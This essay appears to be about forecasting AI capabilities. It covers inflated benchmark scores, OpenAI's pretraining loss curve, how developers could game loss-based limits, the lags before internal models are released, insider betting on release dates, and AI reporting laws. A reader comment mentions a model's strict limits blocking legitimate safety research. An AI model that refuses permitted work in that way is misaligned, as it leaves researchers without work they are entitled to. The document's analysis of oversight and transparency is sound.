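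Singh and colleagues could count Meta's private variants but could not see their scores, so how much Meta gained remains unknown. Their simulation doesn't help much in estimating the gain, because they give its result as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Eight of the 13 authors also worked for Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes with Meta. They disclose this, and their affiliation doesn't change the statistical point that picking the best of several scores tends to inflate the result.

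Private testing also gives a developer data, because it receives the requests that visitors type. In one experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70 percent. The model's win rate rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent on a test that closely tracks the Arena, with little benefit on other tasks. Such a gain would survive a retest, unlike one due to luck, and readers could mistake it for a gain in general ability. Retesting also can't verify a published score if the public gets a different model. Dataconomy reports that Meta admitted to promoting scores from a version other than the one available.

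Singh and colleagues proposed that the site permanently publish every score and limit each developer to perhaps three private variants at a time. With three attempts, the average excess from luck would drop from 22 points to 9, and publishing every score would let readers see the excess instead of guessing at it. Capability indexes, which came into wider use after this episode, also reduce the effect of any one inflated score. If one of ten equally weighted scores is 2 standard deviations too high, their average is only 0.2 standard deviations too high.

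### o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25 percent of FrontierMath, a set of original, very difficult problems written by mathematicians. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, tested the public version of o3 the following April and found that it solved about 10 percent.

The two tests differed in several ways. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes Epoch AI comparing a November 2024 version of the benchmark, which had 180 problems, with a February 2025 version, which had 290. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, said that the public o3 "is a different model", tuned for chat and products. Every version on sale also used less computing power than the one the foundation had tested. An OpenAI employee said the company had optimised the released model for speed and real-world use.

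The difference in problems can't explain the whole gap if the larger set contained the smaller one. A score of 25 percent on 180 problems means 45 correct answers. Even if o3 had failed all 110 added problems, it would have scored 45/290, or 15.5 percent. Chance is also unlikely to explain the gap, because 15 points is about four times the random error in comparing the two scores. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from differences in the model and the computing power used to produce its answers.

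So the announced score could accurately reflect what OpenAI could do in December 2024 with a lot of computing power, and still be 2.5 times too high for what customers received in April. A forecaster should decide which of these a question is about before using either figure. Crouse reports in *OpenAI's o3* that the public o3 came third in Epoch AI's updated ranking, behind two other OpenAI models, the better of which scored between 15 and 19 percent.

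The announcement immediately raised expectations. In *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a personal post, an employee of the European AI Office recalls being "really freaked out" by the 25 percent score. The benchmark's lead mathematician was also shocked, and expected o3 to easily win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The post concludes that they had overreacted, citing o3-mini, a smaller model that scored 20 percent and was already available to the public.

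Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI also commissioned and owned 300 of the test's problems, and had access to the problems and solutions except for a set that Epoch AI was holding back. Epoch AI could test any model on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions with anyone else, and it needed permission even to reveal that OpenAI was involved. Epoch AI asked to disclose OpenAI's involvement before the benchmark's launch in November 2024 but received permission only ahead of the o3 announcement, so many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know who was paying for them.

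None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers. According to The Decoder, the company had a verbal agreement with Epoch AI not to train on the material. But outsiders had no way to verify this agreement, and OpenAI's rivals could not use the same problems to prepare.

Epoch AI responded by preparing 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. If a model did much better on the other 250, people would suspect that it had learned from their solutions. This check is fairly weak because, for a model that solves about a quarter of the problems, the comparison has a random error of about 7 percentage points and would reliably reveal only an advantage of 13 points or more.

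Disclosure has improved since then. Epoch AI promised to tell contributors and the public from the start about sponsors and their access to data. The January 2026 version of the FrontierMath data at Our World in Data uses Epoch AI's own test results and includes a note that OpenAI has exclusive access to part of the benchmark. Anyone who downloads the scores today can learn of a conflict of interest that some of the problem writers were unaware of in 2024.

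### OpenAI's loss curve

Pretraining loss depends on the text that a developer uses to measure it, though it seems harder to present favorably than a benchmark score because it comes from the training process itself and has no pass mark. OpenAI measured it on some of its own code, which it had kept out of its models' training data. Outsiders can't repeat that measurement because they have neither the code nor most of the models as they were straight after pretraining.

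METR puts the break in the curve at February 2026. The earlier rate of 0.022 a year adds up to a fall of 0.088 over four years, and the later rate of 0.156 a year adds up to a fall of 0.117 in nine months. Perplexity itself improved by about 2 percent a year before the break and about 14 percent a year after it.

The early stretch looks even flatter when the models are viewed individually. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. GPT-4.5, a larger model, was an exception, and GPT-5.5 later scored about the same. The sustained improvement began with GPT-5.3 and was large by GPT-6.2. There is a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the next model, which OpenAI has not released.

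OpenAI published the figures to support a policy. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the post the most important thing the company had published in a while and hoped it would lead developers to agree on common limits. The long flat stretch in the graph is some evidence of candour, because a company that only wanted to impress people could have started the graph in 2026. But the flat stretch also makes the recent fall look more dramatic, which helps the case for limits.

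### Why the curve bent

Rough arithmetic shows that gw's explanation, a backlog of scaling and research, could be enough to cause the bend in the loss curve. Part of the loss is unavoidable because nobody can predict text perfectly. Suppose the avoidable part was 0.4 at the start of 2026, and every tenfold increase in effective compute (raw compute multiplied by efficiency gains) removes 15 percent of it. A normal year, with the 9-fold increase from the example in Anthropic's policy, would lower the loss by about 0.06. Three normal years would lower it by 0.149, close to the 0.156 that METR found for one year. A company that applied two delayed years of progress along with the current year's would produce roughly that curve.

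On these assumptions, the old rate of 0.022 was less than half the normal rate. The new rate is only 2.7 times the normal one, and it is "seven times as fast" partly because the old rate comes from an unusually bad period. In the year after OpenAI had used up the backlog, the loss would fall by about 0.04.

The result depends heavily on how much an increase in compute reduces the avoidable loss. If a tenfold increase removes only 10 percent of it, the steep year contains almost five normal years of progress, more than a two-year backlog could explain. OpenAI could narrow the range of possible results by publishing the compute used for each of the 13 models.

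The change of tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) between GPT-4 and GPT-4o could have distorted the older part of the curve. Suppose the old tokenizer split a passage into 250 tokens and a model's average loss was 0.60 per token, or 150 in total. If the new tokenizer splits the same passage into 230 tokens, a model that predicts the passage equally well still has a total loss of 150, but its average loss is about 0.65 per token. It looks worse by about 0.05, which is more than two years of progress at the old rate.

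If OpenAI did not correct for this, the true fall from 2022 through 2025 was larger than the graph shows. Adding 0.05 to the 0.088 gives a total fall of 0.138, or about 0.035 a year, which reduces the acceleration from sevenfold to about 4.5-fold. But the switch happened long before February 2026, so it can't have caused the steep fall that followed.

OpenAI acknowledges that it held out only a small amount of data, so each model's average loss depends partly on luck. Suppose the code is equivalent to 1,000 independent tokens, and the difference between two models' losses varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.5. The random error in comparing their average losses is then 0.5/√1000, or about 0.016. That is most of a year's progress at the old rate but only a tenth of a year's progress at the new one. Noise could therefore have hidden real improvement before 2026, but it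 is unlikely to have caused the recent fall.

A bias in the test code could have a larger effect. OpenAI's newer models might predict that code unusually well if they trained on more code in the company's style, or if OpenAI's models wrote some of the test code. Their loss on other text would then have fallen less than their loss on the test code. OpenAI could check for this bias by measuring the loss of all 13 models on a second, larger text from another source.

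AI may also have done some of the research behind the fall. METR's finding that AI accelerated research at Anthropic makes this plausible at OpenAI too, but the loss curve alone can't show who or what found an improvement. Lorica reports that Pachocki expects a burst of advances in training methods as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. By that forecast, AI's largest effect would come after the period on the graph. AI could also have helped OpenAI apply its backlog faster, in which case both explanations are partly right.

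| What OpenAI could publish | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|
| Training compute for each model | How much of the fall came from larger runs |
| Loss per character instead of per token | Whether the tokenizer change flattened the early curve |
| Loss on a second text from outside the company | Whether the test code favours newer models |
| When each improvement was found and first used | Whether old research arrived all at once |
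| How much of that research AI did | Whether faster progress is likely to continue |

Even without these details, new models will help to distinguish between the main explanations. Six more months should lower the loss by about 0.02 if the fall comes mostly from a backlog that OpenAI has now used up, or by about 0.08 if the steep trend continues. The difference is nearly four times the random error in the example, so a forecaster would learn a lot from one or two more points, provided that OpenAI publishes them even when they are unflattering.

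Curves from other companies would also help. Cotra hoped they would follow OpenAI's example, and Anthropic has since done so. Outsiders can't compare the levels of the two companies' curves, because each depends on different text, but they can compare when the curves bend. A backlog at one company would not easily explain a bend at several companies in the same months.

### Common limits based on loss

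Pachocki proposes common limits on loss, which have an advantage over a compute threshold because loss also reflects better data and methods. A METR employee quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase makes this point, noting that much of the recent acceleration appears to come from more efficient use of compute.

In his reply of December 4, Kaplan objects that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, that developers can game it, and that loss values are not comparable between companies. GPT-4o and o3 support the first objection because they have similar loss but index scores of 127 and 149. A limit just beyond GPT-4o's loss would have allowed o3, even though o3 scores 22 points higher, a larger gap than the one between o3 and Claude Fable 5.

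If developers had set a loss limit between the losses of GPT-5.2 and GPT-4.5, it could have stopped GPT-4.5 in February 2025 but would not have applied to GPT-5.2, a more capable model that OpenAI released ten months later.

The same problem appears across the industry. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capability index has risen 90 percent faster since April 2024, and links the change roughly to the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly moved during most of that period, so a trigger based only on loss would have registered almost none of the acceleration.

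*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the index to IQ, where the size of a point depends on modelling assumptions. METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete also began rising faster in 2024, but the post argues that both measures may share the same flaw and so don't confirm each other. These objections are a good reason to doubt the exact figure of 90 percent. Loss is still an incomplete measure, though, because o3 could solve problems that GPT-4o could not, regardless of the scale used.

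Early in 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that governments were basing AI laws on pretraining scale just as companies turned to reasoning techniques. That described OpenAI accurately in 2025, but its pretraining began to improve quickly again in 2026. A rule that used only pretraining measures would have missed the turn to reasoning, and one that dropped them after 2025 would have missed the renewed progress in pretraining.

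Kaplan is also right that developers could game a limit. A company near the limit could choose text that its model predicts badly. It could also declare pretraining finished early and train the model on the remaining text in the next stage. Picking the worst of several measurements would help it less. With the random error of 0.016 from the earlier example, the worst of ten independent scores would be about 0.025 too high on average, which equals only two months of progress at the new rate. A regulator should therefore worry more about who chooses the text and defines the end of pretraining than about repeated measurements.

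Lorica mentions another of Anthropic's concerns, that developers held at a limit could use the time to find better training methods. When the limit rose, they might then make a sudden jump, much like the one gw sees in OpenAI's curve. That would defeat part of the limit's purpose, although developers would have had more time to learn to monitor their models.

The lack of comparability is easier to fix. An independent body could keep a secret text, have every developer measure its models' loss on it, and calculate the loss per character so that differences between tokenizers don't affect the result. A company that trained on more text of the same kind would still have an advantage, so the test would need a broad mixture of text. Until such a test exists, Don't Worry About the Vase suggests looking at how loss changes between models from the same company. This is enough for a rule that starts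 a review when a company's loss falls unusually fast, but a single limit for all companies needs values that can be compared between them.

Anthropic has its own interests, since a limit would bind it as well as its rivals. It had said it preferred tests of what models can do, but Don't Worry About the Vase complained on November 30 that the company had not named a specific alternative measure. Kaplan's objections are good reasons not to use loss alone but weaker reasons to discard it, because loss can give early warning of progress that tests of finished models would show months later.

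### Google DeepMind's two accounts of its progress

Google DeepMind published a conclusion about the speed of its own R&D without giving outsiders the means to check it. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concluded that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work. On November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the company's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) also links recursive self-improvement to a faster release schedule of four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18.

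Both accounts could be true if AI is only offsetting a slowdown, the case Anthropic's July revision addressed. AI's contribution may also have grown in the six weeks between the statements. But the statements had different audiences, and a finding of acceleration in a safety report could lead to demands for more safeguards, while the same claim in an interview makes the company look successful.

The published figures on code don't settle whether there has been a dramatic speed-up. The share of code changes with about 75 percent AI involvement rose from 44 percent in April to 91 percent in September, according to The News International, but around 88 percent of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. Someone could quote the rise to argue for such a speed-up or the 88 percent figure to argue against it.

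Google's conclusion relied partly on an internal capability index. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that this index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment. To check these results, an outsider would need the tests in the index, their weights, every model's scores and the range of error. They would also need to know how Google built the scale, because that affects whether progress looks steady. If four successive models can complete tasks of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, progress accelerates on a linear scale but follows a straight line on a logarithmic one.

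A public index offers a rough check on Google's October conclusion. Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 in November 2025, with a range of about 151.5 to 158.4. At 14 points a year, a Google model released eleven months later would score about 167, and at twice that pace it would score about 180. The gap between those forecasts is large enough to detect despite the uncertainty in each score. A score near 180 would cast doubt on Google's conclusion, though it could also reflect a single unusually good model. Neither score would show whether AI, extra compute or more staff was responsible, and the index can't include models that Google is still using only internally.

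## Allowing for unreleased models and release plans

Public trend lines leave out unreleased models, so forecasts based on these trends are always somewhat out of date. The lag is the time between a model's first use inside the company and its release. Each developer sets this lag and can lengthen it without telling anyone.

By November 2026, there were signs that public models had fallen well behind unreleased ones. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep the strongest models for internal use only. The sources gave no scores, so forecasters can't convert their accounts into index points. But an Anthropic mathematician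 had recently used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

### What separates outsiders from the best models

*Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from mid-2026, lists five reasons why outsiders work with weaker models than a developer's own staff. Each affects a forecast differently:

- **Non-release.** The developer never offers the model to the public, so outsiders never get to test it.
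- **Deployment lag.** Staff use the model first, so its public score arrives late.
- **Safeguards.** The public version refuses some requests, and outside tests may understate what the model can do.
- **Cost and rate limits.** Outsiders can't afford as many attempts, or as much computing power for each one.
- **Elicitation.** Staff can train the model further for a particular task, which outsiders often can't do.

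The post predicted that safeguards would matter little, but several readers disagreed. One said restrictions on cybersecurity work had recently been a huge problem for their safety research. Another reported that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could not use Claude Fable without its strict limits on AI research. Those limits block the kind of work that someone forecasting R&D acceleration would want to test.

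Developers can also release models in stages. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to partners that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity. On June 9, it released Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to vetted partners (Fortune, 2026). Fable 5's score of about 162 therefore describes what the public could use in June, and Anthropic's partners may have had a better model.

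*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why a developer might keep its best models to itself. The models could automate the work of AI researchers, who are scarce and expensive, and rivals could not learn from a model they couldn't use. The main argument against withholding models is the lost revenue. A reader of *Model access for third-parties* asked how developers could keep growing without selling better models. The post's author replied that sales of existing models could keep spreading and that investors could see private demonstrations, but gave only about a 10 percent chance that Mythos-level models would be the last on general sale.

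### Measured lags

Buck Shlegeris, head of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives lags for GPT-4 and o1 in *How useful is the information you get*. The dates for Mythos Preview come from Anthropic's documents.

| Model | Start | End | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI finishes pretraining | Public release | About 7 months |
| o1 | Earliest known date of the project, November 2023 | Public release, September 2024 | About 10 months |
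| Claude Mythos Preview | First internal use, February 24, 2026 | Anthropic publishes test results, April 7 | 6 weeks |
| Fable 5, the first public model of the Mythos class | First internal use of Mythos Preview | Public release, June 9 | 15 weeks |

The lags aren't directly comparable because they start and end at different events. OpenAI still had work to do on GPT-4 after pretraining, and Stix and colleagues count six months of internal availability instead of seven. In November 2023, the project behind o1 was probably quite different from the model that OpenAI released. Shlegeris puts the wait for Mythos Preview's results at one month, but it was six weeks according to the dates in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Those results came largely from Anthropic, and most outsiders still could not test the model.

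An average of past lags is probably too short, because it includes only models that outsiders eventually learned about. In mid-2024, nobody outside OpenAI could have put o1 in the table, and the same is true today of any model a developer is still hiding.

### The value of inside information

Shlegeris thinks a job at a company like OpenAI or Anthropic would be about as useful to him as seeing now what he will know as an outsider in 2.5 months. He isn't very sure of the estimate, but the company employees he asked gave a similar median answer.

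He thinks the most valuable inside information is about safety work, including how companies train models to behave well and what goes wrong. He ranks early knowledge of capabilities second. It was worth more when OpenAI could keep GPT-4 to itself for months, but competition now pushes companies to release most models soon after testing them. He ranks technical secrets last, partly because models that anyone can download are not far behind, and people can learn a lot from them about how training works.

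Employees also know less than outsiders might suppose. They learn mainly about their own company, which may keep some projects secret from them. ChatGPT's success surprised even the people who built it, and DeepSeek-V3 was much better than most people at American AI companies expected.

The 2.5 months is an estimate of how useful inside information is for making AI go well, so a forecaster shouldn't use it as the lag in capability. Shlegeris also talks to company researchers all the time, so someone who relies on published material would gain more from a job inside a company than he would. *Model access for third-parties* estimates that public models will probably trail the best internal ones by three to six months, but this figure and Shlegeris's are both informed guesses.

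Shlegeris expects the information gap to shrink in the short term and then to widen when AI greatly accelerates AI research. A company that was clearly ahead would feel less pressure to release its best model. It might sell finished products that reveal little about the model underneath, and gossip might stop reaching outsiders. Laws requiring companies to report on internal use could offset some of this.

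Each month of lag would also matter more. *Model access for third-parties* illustrates this with a projection in which AI makes software research 2.8 times as fast in June 2028 and 1,700 times as fast in May 2029. Outsiders using models three months older would work about 2 times as fast on the earlier date and 84 times as fast on the later one. The advantage of the newest model would therefore grow from 1.4-fold to 20-fold, although the lag stayed the same. The dates are speculative, and according to the post, these numbers probably overstate the gap because many outsiders do work that AI speeds up less.

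The debates that Mills describes suggest that safety concerns could also widen the gap. Her sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI were struggling to make their strongest models safe enough to release, and OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Outsiders would be just as far behind if developers held models back for safety as if they did so to stay ahead of rivals.

### Correcting a forecast for the lag

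Suppose a capability index rises 24 points a year, or 2 points a month, and a trigger has a threshold 9 points above the best public score. An outsider who extends the public trend expects a model to reach the threshold in 4.5 months. But if the developer's best internal model is four months ahead, it already scores 8 points more than the public one. Only 1 point remains, so the threshold is about two weeks away. In general,

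time left = (threshold − public score) / monthly progress − lag

The outsider seldom knows the lag exactly. If it is equally likely to be any value from two to six months, there is a 38 percent chance that it exceeds 4.5 months and that a model above the threshold already exists. The uncorrected forecast implies that this chance is zero.

The formula also assumes that internal progress has continued at the public pace. If internal progress doubled to 4 points a month after the developer finished its best public model, the internal model is 16 points ahead and crossed the threshold more than seven weeks ago. Scores rise in jumps as new models arrive, so the formula gives only an average, and the next model could overshoot the threshold by several points.

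A changing lag distorts the trend itself. Suppose internal models improve by a steady 24 points a year, and over one year the developer gradually lengthens the lag from two months to six. The public sees only eight months of progress that year, so the index rises by 16 points. Forecasters would report that AI progress had slowed by a third, although it had not slowed. Shortening the lag from six months back to two over a year would raise the public index by 32 points.

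A forecaster can detect this by plotting each model twice, by release date and by date of first internal use. Developers don't always publish the internal date, but Anthropic gives it in the system card for Mythos Preview. If the trend is straight when plotted by internal date but bends when plotted by release date, a change in the lag between the two dates explains the bend.

Whether to apply the correction depends on which models the trigger counts. If it counts only public models and the lag stays at four months, 4.5 months is the right forecast of when it will fire. By then, the developer will have had a model above the threshold for four months.

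### How release plans affect markets and forecasting questions

Some prediction markets are about release dates, which the developer largely controls. Suppose a contract's price implies a 60 percent chance that a company will release its next model by December 31, and the chief executive then hints at a big launch. If similar hints came before 80 percent of past launches and in 20 percent of periods without a launch, the chance of a release rises to 86 percent. If they came in half of the periods without a launch, the chance rises only to 71 percent.

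A short delay can move the price much further. If the company postpones the launch from December 30 to January 5, the contract becomes worthless, but in the example above, AI progresses by only about 0.4 index points in those six days. A forecaster should be careful about treating a fall in the market price as evidence of slower progress. If the internal model is as good as before, a delay just widens the gap between it and the public models. A delay caused by a disappointing test result would justify a lower capability forecast, but one caused by a safety concern might mean that the model is unusually strong.

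The wording of a question can matter as much as the date. For example, a forecaster at the start of 2026 could have asked when Anthropic's Mythos class of models would reach various stages.

| Wording | Earliest date that would count |
|---|---|
| "Use internally" | February 24 |
| "Announce" | April 7 |
| "Release" | April 7 if partners count, June 9 if they don't |
| "Make available to the public" | June 9 |

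Anthropic's system card supports both readings of "release". In it, the company wrote that it chose to "release the model to a small number of partners" but not to release it for general availability. Fortune reported that a data leak had revealed the model's existence in March, before Anthropic announced it, so March is another possible date.

The word "available" can be ambiguous too. *Model access for third-parties* observed in late June that the public could not get the most powerful models at any price, and one of its readers recalled that Fable was first online for only a "day or so". The questions "Could the public use a Mythos-class model on June 30?" and "Had Anthropic released one by then?" might therefore have had different answers.

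Developers also choose their models' names. A forecasting question about the public release of "Claude Mythos" would not have counted Fable 5, even though both models belong to the same class.

A better question would specify the access and ability that matter, whatever the developer calls the model. The post suggests asking whether PauseAI UK, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, could use it, since a developer would be unlikely to give such a group special access. The question could also require a minimum index score and continuous availability for, say, 14 days, so that a weaker model with the expected name or a brief launch would not count.

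### Employees who bet on confidential plans

Someone who knows a model's release date can profit from these markets. The Information's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* describes accounts that bet on OpenAI releasing a new language model by December 13, 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, and four of the accounts together made more than $13,000.

Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* describes a larger case. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, people opened 13 accounts and used them to bet a total of $309,486 on the launch date. The data company Unusual Whales flagged these bets among 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts, covering products such as GPT-5 and the video generator Sora.

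Trading patterns alone don't prove that the account holders had inside information, since an analyst who searches for suspicious winners will also find a few who guessed correctly. But OpenAI fired an employee after an internal investigation found that they had used confidential company information in connection with prediction markets. The company reminded staff that it prohibits this.

The best-documented case of alleged insider trading at an AI developer concerns search data. In May 2026, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google engineer, with fraud and money laundering. Its *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* alleges that he used Google's confidential data to risk about $2.75 million on Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets, and made about $1.2 million. According to the law firm Sidley's *Prediction Market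 “Insider Trading” Revisited* (2026), he allegedly bet on who would top Google's annual search rankings, and the regulator of US commodity markets sued him the day he was charged. Law360's *Defense Gears Up To Fight Polymarket Insider Trading Case* reports that his lawyers are considering several defences against what it calls novel claims. The outcome could affect how much legal risk an employee would take by betting on a model release.

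The Information found that more companies were extending their bans on insider share trading to prediction markets. Apple restricted betting by employees and contractors in a November 2026 filing, according to AppleInsider's *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets* (2026).

The platforms have started to punish insiders too. Kalshi suspended a video editor for two years, fined him $20,000 and alerted federal regulators after he traded about $4,000 on markets about his employer, the YouTube star MrBeast. MrBeast also fired him (Fortune, 2026). By August, Polymarket had referred dozens of its own traders to the Justice Department (Tupikova, 2026).

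### Does insider trading make prices more accurate?

Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, used to defend trading by insiders, saying that the market "creates this financial incentive to divulge information". The argument has some merit. If a contract on a launch costs 40 cents and an employee knows that the launch is tomorrow, the employee's purchases push the price towards a dollar, which informs everyone who sees it.

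But the browser bets gave the public less than two days' notice of the launch date and no information about how well the product worked. Employees might sometimes trade months ahead, but plans often change, so their safest time to bet is shortly before the launch, when the information is least useful to a forecaster.

Insiders also make trading more expensive for everyone else. If nobody has inside information, a dealer can buy and sell a contract that has an even chance of paying a dollar at 50 cents. If one trader in ten knows the outcome, the dealer loses money to those traders and must sell at 55 cents and buy at 45 to break even. With three informed traders in ten, those prices become 65 and 35. An outsider who does research and estimates the chance at 60 percent would expect to profit by buying at 55 cents but not at 65. At the higher price, the outsider would have no reason to trade,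 and perhaps no reason to do the research.

A price is also easier to manipulate when traders expect insiders to move it. Someone at a developer could open several new accounts, buy heavily and wait for other traders to mistake the purchases for a leak. None of the cases above involved this, but it might not take much money in a small market. Employees with bets would gain from leaking plans or arguing for a particular launch date. Companies worried about leaks might tell their staff less.

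Tarek Mansour, Kalshi's chief executive, argues that transparent trading helps expose insiders (Stephanie, 2026, *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*). The Information and Unusual Whales did use public trading records to find suspicious accounts. But those records don't show how many insiders went unnoticed, and an article on insider trading across prediction markets (Fortune, 2026) describes it as nearly certain that there were others.

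Insider trading therefore probably makes prices more accurate in the last few days before a launch but harms the longer-range markets that would be more useful for planning. If the price of a release contract suddenly jumps, a forecaster should update the expected launch date but wait for test results before changing a capability forecast.

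## Requiring developers to report

A law can require developers to hand over figures that outsiders would otherwise have to estimate. Lawmakers must decide which facts developers have to report, at what stage of a model's life and how often, who receives the reports, how much of them the public sees, and what the penalty is for failing to comply. None of the main American or European laws requires a developer to tell the public how much compute it used to train a model, how well its unreleased models perform, or when its staff began using them.

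### What to report, and at what stage

A reporting rule can require developers to publish figures or conclusions. A conclusion such as "the risk is low" reveals little to rivals, but readers have to trust whoever reached it. Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" is an example. If the company had been required to publish its central estimate, the range of error and the threshold, readers could have seen how close it was to the threshold without other developers learning how to train a better model.

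| Stage | What a developer can report | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Planned compute, dates and site | Gives the most warning, and regulators can later compare the run with the plan | Plans change, and nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do |
| During training | Compute used so far, loss, early test results | Regulators can still act before the model is finished | The data are sensitive and soon out of date |
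| First internal use | Test scores, who uses the model and for what | Covers models that never reach the public | The law has to define "use" |
| Release | Full test results and safeguards | Testing is finished, and outsiders can try the model themselves | Too late for a trigger about AI that speeds up research inside the company |

Release is the easiest stage to write into law because everyone can see when it happens. But Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argued in Transformer that the public should hear about new capabilities closer to when developers notice them.

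Reports can follow a fixed schedule or be due whenever something important changes. A fixed schedule is easier to enforce, but the data get old. If a quarterly report takes 30 days to prepare, its figures are between 30 and 120 days old when people rely on them. At 24 index points a year, they are 2 to 8 points behind. A duty to report important changes is faster but depends on the developer to notice a change and call it important. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) combines the two by proposing a report every 90 days or after any significant change, whichever comes first.

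Who receives the reports matters as much as when they are due. Developers will share more with a regulator than with the public, but forecasters benefit from a confidential report only if the regulator publishes something based on it.

### The main laws

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 created the first American reporting duty based on compute. It required developers to tell the Commerce Department about training runs above 10^26 FLOP, including planned runs. In 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule was final.

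States then took over, beginning with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in its final form in March 2026, according to MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026). The table uses the text of that final version, published as the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The European Union has a binding AI Act, and developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to comply with it.

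| | 2023 executive order | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Revoked | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| Compute threshold | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
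| Before release | Training plans, security measures and safety-test results | Summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | The same, but the regulator must agree to another schedule | Notice within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it |
| At release | No separate report | A public report with summaries of risk assessments | The same | A report to the EU's AI Office, under the Code |
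| Serious incidents | No separate duty | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | Within 2 to 15 days, under the Code |
| Recipient | Commerce Department | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office |
| Largest fine | Set by the law behind the order | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
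| What a forecaster sees | Nothing | Safety frameworks and release reports | The same | A list of covered models and some summaries |

In California and New York, the full duties apply only to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, so a well-funded start-up could train a model above the compute threshold without having to submit a summary about internal use. It would still have to report incidents and publish a basic release report, but California's fines apply only to the larger companies.

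The basic report contains almost nothing that a forecaster could use. It covers the developer's website and contact details, the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Larger developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They need not publish the compute figure that brought the model under the law. If a developer says the law requires its report, readers at least learn that the developer considers the model to be above 10^26 FLOP.

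The 10^26 FLOP threshold may miss important models. OpenAI may have trained GPT-5 with less, in which case neither state's rules would cover it, though the EU's lower threshold very probably would. Barnett adds that new methods for training across many small sites could make large runs harder to spot. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, whether to update the state's definitions. The law directs it to prefer definitions that people outside the company can verify, which would be an improvement.

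New York's law lets the new office consider further reporting or publication requirements where these would promote safety and transparency. This could help forecasters a lot, because the office could presumably ask developers for compute totals or the dates of first internal use without waiting for another law.

Other states are moving in the same direction. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state with such a law, and defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as well. But a framework describes how a developer plans to manage risk, and forecasters can't learn from it how capable the next model is.

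### How a developer can comply and reveal very little

Suppose a developer's staff start using a model in January that scores 16 points higher than the company's best public model, and the company plans to release it in August. California's law requires the developer to send the state a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer writes the summary itself, and the law doesn't require it to include a score, a date of first use or a comparison with public models. The developer might comply by writing in a few sentences that it assessed the risk and found it low.

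The summary may also arrive late. If Anthropic had filed a quarterly summary on February 23, 2026, the day before its staff first used Claude Mythos Preview, the next one would have been due around May 23, more than six weeks after the company announced the model.

Once the state has the summary, only staff who need the information may see it, and the public can't request it under the state's open-records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report of anonymised totals, but the report will cover incidents, not the summaries. A forecaster's estimate would therefore be 16 points too low from January to August, even though the developer had followed every rule.

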